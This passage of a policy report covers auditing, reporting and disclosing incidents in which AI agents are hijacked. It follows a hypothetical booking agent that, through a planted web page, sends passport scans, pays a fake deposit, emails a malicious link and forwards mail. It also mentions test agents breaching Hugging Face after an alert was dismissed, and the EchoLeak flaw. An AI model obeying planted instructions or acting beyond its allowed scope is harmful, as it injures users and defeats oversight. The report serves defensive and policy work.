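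The limits on scope seem to be the most serious problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff investigated an alert on 27 June, connected it to the test and the agents' message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the test. Two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but nobody outside the company has checked its account of why the warning failed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report also left out the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents.

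The two reports also give different impressions of how well AI can read logs. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings could be right, because flagging one suspicious passage is easier than reconstructing a week of activity by 1,200 agents. But OpenAI ran its test after it knew what the attack looked like, and the investigators didn't check the result.

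METR says it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage others from inviting outsiders in. It acknowledges that these concerns affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Proposals for mandatory outside auditors

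Anthropic has made several of the current proposals. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for frontier developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their safety tests and risk reports. According to Quartz (2026), the plan would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

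In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Its chief executive then proposed requiring such access by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace of development. An embedded evaluator has access much like an employee's, so one at OpenAI could in principle have looked into the June alert without negotiating the scope first.

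Arnold and Llerena would give authorities investigative powers and use outside auditors to gather facts after an incident. Massachusetts may require independent testing of the most capable models. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the state senate passed this requirement, but the house version of the bill doesn't include it. The bill will fail if the two chambers can't agree by 5 January 2027.

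Amodei's plan has uncertain prospects in Congress. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it drew little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects more interest once Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist.

A common objection is that auditors come to serve the companies they audit, a problem known as capture. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race it wanted to slow. A commercial motive is a good reason not to let companies choose their auditors, though it doesn't make a company's proposal wrong. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list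 and pay them from a fee on the industry.

There is also a **shortage of auditors**. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that one framework for testing models before release relied on private assessors, who would have to build their profession from scratch. It suggested that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies. That argument doesn't apply to deployers, because there are far too many of them for one agency to audit. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that legislators are still learning what the job involves, although California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

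Companies worry about exposing their secrets, and OpenAI gave intellectual property as its reason for many of the redactions. Logs from a deployed agent also contain the victims' secrets, so an auditor who reads the log of Ana's session will see her mail. Auditors should start with recipients, times and tool names, and read the contents only when they can't answer a question without them.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies than for small ones. Six days of AI analysis at OpenAI would have cost about $400,000 at ordinary prices, which is trivial for OpenAI but could bankrupt a small travel company. An ordinary deployer would have far smaller logs to analyze but would still have to pay the investigators.

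These proposals all target the companies that build the most capable models, and most concern testing before anything goes wrong. None would clearly require anyone to audit the travel company's logs.

### Small and large deployers

A travel company with a dozen employees can't keep a forensic team, and the developer probably holds the most useful logs anyway. The company's best protection is a contract, signed before any attack, that requires the developer to preserve the logs on request, search them for the attacker's page and addresses, and return the results within a day. The travel company would then warn Ana and her colleagues without waiting for an audit.

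An outside firm from an approved list could check the search. If the same page had reached thirty companies' agents, one investigation could cover them all, and the developer could pay most of the cost. The firm should report to the data protection authority as well as to the companies, as card investigators report to the card networks. The authority could ask for only the results of a 100-message sample after an attack on six customers, because a full audit would be excessive.

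A bank or a company of Meta's size should hire an outside investigator under contract before anything happens, and have its own staff search the logs as soon as an incident occurs. The contract should let the investigator choose the dates and questions, obtain the raw logs and any second record, and publish a summary. The company could correct errors and remove real secrets, but the report would have to mention each removal, and the regulator would get the full version. The investigator's factual findings would be available to victims, but lawyers could still give the company confidential advice in a separate document.

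When an attack spreads across several large companies, or one of them refuses access, only a body with legal powers can assemble the full record. In Europe that would usually be the data protection authorities, working across borders. The United States has no standing board for this, so the job would fall mostly to state attorneys general, who can demand documents but would be doing so to prepare a possible lawsuit.

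## What a disclosure should contain for each audience

Once someone has searched the logs, the travel company has to decide who should get which findings. Ana needs to know which mail setting to change. An engineer at the developer needs the exact text of the hotel page, which is no use to Ana and could help other attackers if the company published it. Two groups of researchers have proposed what reports on agent incidents should contain, but both wrote more for investigators than for victims.

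### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrowed their approach from aviation, where analysts trace an accident back from a pilot's mistake to the supervision and organisation behind it. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups:

- **System factors** stay the same each time the agent runs. They include the training data, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model and its tools.
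- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as an unclear request, a tool with too much access or a web page containing planted instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in what the agent does. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice incorrectly. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

In Ana's case, the scaffolding let the agent email attachments to an unknown address without asking her. The context included the poisoned page and access to her whole mailbox, which is more than a hotel booking needs. The cognitive error was treating the page's text as her request. Separating the causes helps because different companies can fix them. The developer could add a confirmation step and the travel company could narrow the mailbox access, even if nobody knows how to stop the model from following instructions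 on the page.

Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They could tell from public information that the scaffolding had failed to filter a malicious email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. Investigators would need Microsoft's logs and the model's reasoning text to find out.

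One proposal separates what a company reports from what it keeps for investigators. The report names the exact model and system version, lists the agent's tools and what each could do, and includes redacted parts of the log. The company keeps the full log, the training records, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before and after the incident, such as the contents of a shopping basket. In a serious case, investigators could also ask to rerun the incident on the same version of the model.

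This division is sensible, but it depends on the company redacting fairly. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that no secure system exists for sharing such material, and that regulators may lack the skill to analyse it. They suggest releasing some incident data publicly, or reporting trends to an oversight body, so that confidential investigations still lead to some public accountability.

### Seventeen elements from 23 experts

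Pustozerova and colleagues focus on attacks. Two editors compared agents with ordinary AI systems and drew on input from 23 experts, each writing within their own specialty. The resulting list of 17 elements is better read as specialists' suggestions than as a consensus, because the experts didn't necessarily endorse every part of the paper.

| Group | Elements | What they would show about Ana's agent |
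|---|---|---|
| The agent and its path | Messages with the user, reasoning text, origin of outside data, data read and written, autonomy as designed, autonomy as used | It read the hotel page, searched her mailbox and sent the scans without asking |
| Its capabilities | Trust boundaries, available tools, tools used, actions on the operating system, identity, chain of delegation, authentication tokens | It used her login to send mail, pay a deposit and change a setting |
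| Its parts and their links | Planned arrangement of agents, actual arrangement, coordination protocols, messages between agents | Whether a separate payment agent made the deposit on its request |

The distinction between design and use helps determine who was at fault. A safeguard failed if the company had designed the agent to ask before every payment and it paid €90 without asking, but there was no such safeguard if the company had let the agent spend freely.

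Pustozerova and colleagues describe the earlier framework by Ezell and colleagues as focused on incidents other than attacks, although it uses prompt injection as an example throughout. The newer list of 17 elements adds reads and writes to memory, delegation between agents, and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. Ezell and colleagues ask for more about how the developer built and changed the system. They also specify which items should stay with the company, while Pustozerova and colleagues don't specify which elements should be mandatory. A company could use the 17 elements to plan its logs and the earlier framework to decide what to release.

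Neither list has an entry for who was harmed, what they lost or whether anyone has told them, so a company could complete both and still not have a notice to send to Ana.

### How reports can leak secrets or mislead

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose confidential information in the resulting report. An attacker who knows the reporting rules could also design an attack that would not show up in the report's required fields.

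Publishing only totals can still reveal individual reports. If an authority announced that travel companies reported 12 incidents last quarter, someone who had filed 11 false reports would learn that a competitor had filed the other one. Reports can also contain hidden data, and planted instructions could mislead an AI agent that helps write them.

The list of 17 elements also creates a risk because it includes authentication tokens. A report should identify which token the agent used and when the company revoked it, but should never contain a working copy of the token.

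Pustozerova and colleagues recommend fixed categories instead of free text, with enough reports in each category that nobody can identify an individual company. But new attacks don't fit old categories. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026), the draft form for European regulators, has 25 options for the nature of an incident, including lost paper and spoken disclosures but not a hijacked AI agent. The travel company would have to choose something like "Phishing / social engineering" and explain the rest in a text box, so regulators couldn't easily count such cases.

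European aviation law has both mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identities from reports, and avoids punishing people who report. Pustozerova and colleagues take this as evidence that a law can require reporting and still protect those who report. Reports without identities work for learning from incidents, but a warning to victims has to identify the company and the event.

### Five audiences

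*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and lists design choices for a reporting system, including its goal and who receives the reports. When an agent has been exploited, the content of each disclosure should depend mainly on what the recipient can do with it. The table lists the proposed content for each audience and how far EU law already requires it.

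| Audience | Content | Timing | What to withhold | EU law today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | What the agent did in their name, what strangers saw or changed, what the company has undone, what to do now, how to claim | The same day if the harm is continuing | The attack's wording, other victims' details | Requires notice of high-risk data breaches, and of exploited flaws to users of covered products. No general duty to cover payments, sent messages or claims |
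| Regulator | Timeline, numbers, risks, remedies, the agent's permissions, gaps in the logs | By the legal deadline, then in stages | Mail contents and working credentials, unless it needs the contents | Requires a breach report. The details specific to agents are only proposed |
| Developer and tool providers | The planted text, times, session numbers, the attacker's addresses and bank account | Within hours | Customer data they don't need | Requires a processor to warn the deployer. Warnings in the other direction mostly depend on contracts |
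| Other deployers at risk | Dates of exposure, the page's address, what to search for, which tool to switch off | Once the developer confirms the route | Victims' names, the attack's wording | Requires a processor to tell each customer whose data was breached. Warning the rest is mostly voluntary |
| Public | What happened, when, how many people, what remains unknown, how to check | At once if the company can't reach people directly, otherwise after the urgent warnings | Personal data, the attack's wording, real trade secrets | Requires an announcement in place of individual breach notices that would take disproportionate effort. Otherwise mostly voluntary |

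For the regulator, the travel company could attach a page to the standard form stating which tools the agent used, under whose identity and with what approval. Three of the questions Arnold and Llerena drew up for OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion would suit any deployer: whether any harm is continuing, whether the company had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it told the people affected. The EDPB's form already has a place for the text of the notice to individuals, so a regulator can spot a vague one. National authorities don't have to adopt the form, though DLA Piper's *EU EDPB common template for breach notifications* (2026) expects many to.

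Messages to tool providers may do the most good for their length. Providers can act on them without waiting for Ana to read a letter. If her mail provider gets the attacker's address, it can look for other mailboxes that forward mail there. Her bank can try to stop the deposit and alert the bank that received it.

The developer is usually the only company that can reach the other deployers, since it knows who its customers are. The largest AI developers have some channels for sharing warnings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response frontier AI risks* describes exchanges about vulnerabilities and threats, separate from mandatory reporting. A small travel company would probably get these warnings only if its developer passed them on.

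A deployer also needs logs to search. After the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the US Cyber Safety Review Board urged cloud providers to include basic audit logs at no extra charge and improve support for victims, as ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* reports. Providers of hosted agents should do the same, because customers can't act on a warning to check their logs if their plan doesn't include any.

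A public statement should also make clear whether its count covers everyone exposed or only the people the agent acted upon.

### A model notice for the travel agent

For phishing cases, the EDPB's draft form instructs companies to separate their messages to the owner of a compromised mailbox, the people who received a phishing email from it, and the people whose data was in the mailbox. Those groups match Ana, her colleagues and her sister almost exactly.

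California requires breach notices to have the title "Notice of Data Breach" and five headings, which Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* lists. The headings cover what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing, what the recipient can do, and where to learn more. They work well for a stolen database but leave no obvious place for what an agent did in someone's name. A notice to Ana in Europe could read as follows.

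> **Our booking agent misused your email account and card**
>
> On 3 March, between 14:02 and 14:11, an attacker took control of our AI booking agent through a hotel web page. You did nothing wrong.
>
> **What the agent did in your name**
> It sent a stranger two passport scans, yours and your sister Marta's. It paid €90 from your card for a room that does not exist, and deleted the confirmation. It emailed a dangerous link to four colleagues. It also set your mailbox to forward new mail to the stranger.
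>
> **What we have done**
> We have cut off the agent's access to your mailbox and card, and warned your colleagues. We have not recovered the €90 or removed the forwarding rule. Your real booking in Lisbon is safe.
>
> **What to do now**
> 1. Open your mail settings and delete any forwarding address you don't recognise.
> 2. Call the number on your bank card and dispute the €90 payment.
> 3. Ask the passport office whether to replace your passport, and tell Marta to do the same.
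>
> **What we don't know**
> We don't know what the stranger has done with the scans or which forwarded emails they have read. We will update you by 10 March, even if we have learned nothing new.
>
> **Claims and questions**
> If your bank does not refund the €90, we will. Send us the bill for replacing either passport. You can reach our data protection officer through the help page in our app. We will never ask for your password.

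The notice is far shorter than the usual breach letter, and it states what happened without "may" or "potentially" because the log is clear. It lists the forwarding rule first among the tasks because the harm from it grows with every email. The law wouldn't require an offer to pay for the passports, but Ana shouldn't have to work out by herself whether she can claim.

The company shouldn't send this notice to her mailbox while the rule is active, because the attacker would receive a copy. The EDPB warns in its guidelines against using a channel that the breach has compromised, since an attacker could also use it to impersonate the company. A phone call or a message in the app would be safer. The EDPB also calls for a dedicated message, not one included in a newsletter. It doesn't consider a press release or corporate blog sufficient on its own.

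Ana's colleagues need only a few lines:

> At 14:08 on 3 March you received a link from Ana's address. An attacker sent it through our booking agent. Please don't open it. If you already have, tell your IT team now. You can phone Ana to check that this warning is real.

The last sentence is there because they may take the warning itself for a scam.

### Uncertain scope and victims the company cannot identify

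The model notice is for customers whose logs are clear. In the worked count of victims, the company confirmed 800 affected customers, and the logs were missing for up to 1,200 more. Those 1,200 should get a different notice saying that the company has lost the records and can't tell whether the attacker used their accounts. The notice should not say there is "no evidence" of misuse, and it should ask them to check their sent mail, card payments and forwarding rules.

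The gateway recorded no email or payment for the other customers with missing logs, but an attacker could still have changed their mail settings. Briefly asking them to check for an unfamiliar forwarding address would cover that possibility.

Companies have no address on file for some victims. Ana's notice says whose passport the agent sent so that she can tell her sister. If nobody can pass on the message, a company should inform people as soon as it becomes feasible, under the EDPB's guidelines. One such opportunity is when someone asks what data the company holds about them and supplies contact details, but this helps only people who already suspect something.

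The guidelines also suggest making information available on demand. The company could set up a page where anyone can enter an email address to find out whether the hijacked agent wrote to it. The company should email the answer to that address rather than show it on the screen, so that strangers can't check whether other people were contacted.

California allows a company to give substitute notice if it lacks contact details, if individual notices would cost more than $250,000 or if more than 500,000 residents are affected. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 446*, the company must then email the people whose addresses it has, post a notice on its website for at least 30 days and inform major statewide media. Few of Ana's colleagues would realise that such a notice applied to them unless it described the email they received.

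### No fix, a police request and notices that teach the attack

If the developer has no fix, the notice should list which functions are unsafe and which the company has switched off, rather than promise a repair "soon". If the company has stopped the whole service, customers also need to know how to manage their bookings without it.

The police may ask a company to keep quiet while they trace the attacker. The EDPB's guidelines allow a justified delay in telling individuals on the advice of law enforcement, but the company must inform them promptly afterwards. California has a similar rule, under which a law enforcement agency must determine that the notice would impede a criminal investigation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

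The travel company should ask for such a request in writing, with a review date, and still report to the regulator on time. It should also ask whether it can send a narrower warning, since telling Ana's colleagues not to open a link reveals little about the investigation. The forwarding rule keeps leaking Ana's mail during any delay. If the police object even to removing the rule, a senior official should have to approve that, because Ana would continue to be harmed without knowing it.

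Others can also learn the attack from a notice, so only the developer should receive the planted text, and privately. Other deployers can usually find the page in their logs using its address and the dates. If many pages carry the same attack, the developer could search its customers' sessions without sending them the text.

Criminals also copy genuine notices. Once the incident is in the news, Ana may get a fake one asking her to "secure" her account. The model notice therefore contains no login link and directs her to her own mail settings, the phone number on her card and the company's app.

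### Notifying early or waiting for the full picture

The strongest reason to wait is that early findings are often wrong, as Salesloft's were about the scope of the Drift thefts. An early notice can also alarm people the attack didn't affect, alert the attacker, and take engineers away from stopping the damage. People who read a hurried first message may ignore a more accurate second one.

Legislators disagree about how much time to allow for notification. California lets companies delay while they determine the scope of a breach, but New York removed that exception in 2024, according to Fisher Phillips' *California likely to soon require data breach notifications*. Under a GDPR recital, an immediate risk of damage calls for prompt communication, while the need to stop continuing or similar breaches may justify more time.

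Companies have strong reasons to report to regulators early. The EDPB's form lets a company mark its report incomplete, answer some questions "to be determined" and withdraw the report later. Under the guidelines, there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

Early notice can harm individuals because the worry from a false alarm can't be undone. In the worked count, if the company lost its logs at random, about 90 of the 1,200 uncertain customers were victims. Writing to all 1,200 would therefore produce about 1,110 false alarms. If each of those customers spent five minutes checking a mailbox and a card statement, that would take roughly 93 hours in total and cause some anxiety. It would also warn about 90 people that a stranger may be reading their mail. Most customers would probably accept that trade, though it would look worse if only one of the 1,200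 were a victim or if checking took an afternoon.

An early notice can safely tell people what the company has confirmed and what they should do, as long as it doesn't do what Salesloft did and declare others safe. The company can leave the cause, the total affected and the technical explanation for later.

The choice between a fast notice and a complete one also depends on the harm. The warning to Ana's colleagues and the one about her forwarding rule can't wait for a full investigation. For a customer whose only loss is a deleted hotel confirmation that the company has already restored, a complete account next week is better than a confusing one tonight.
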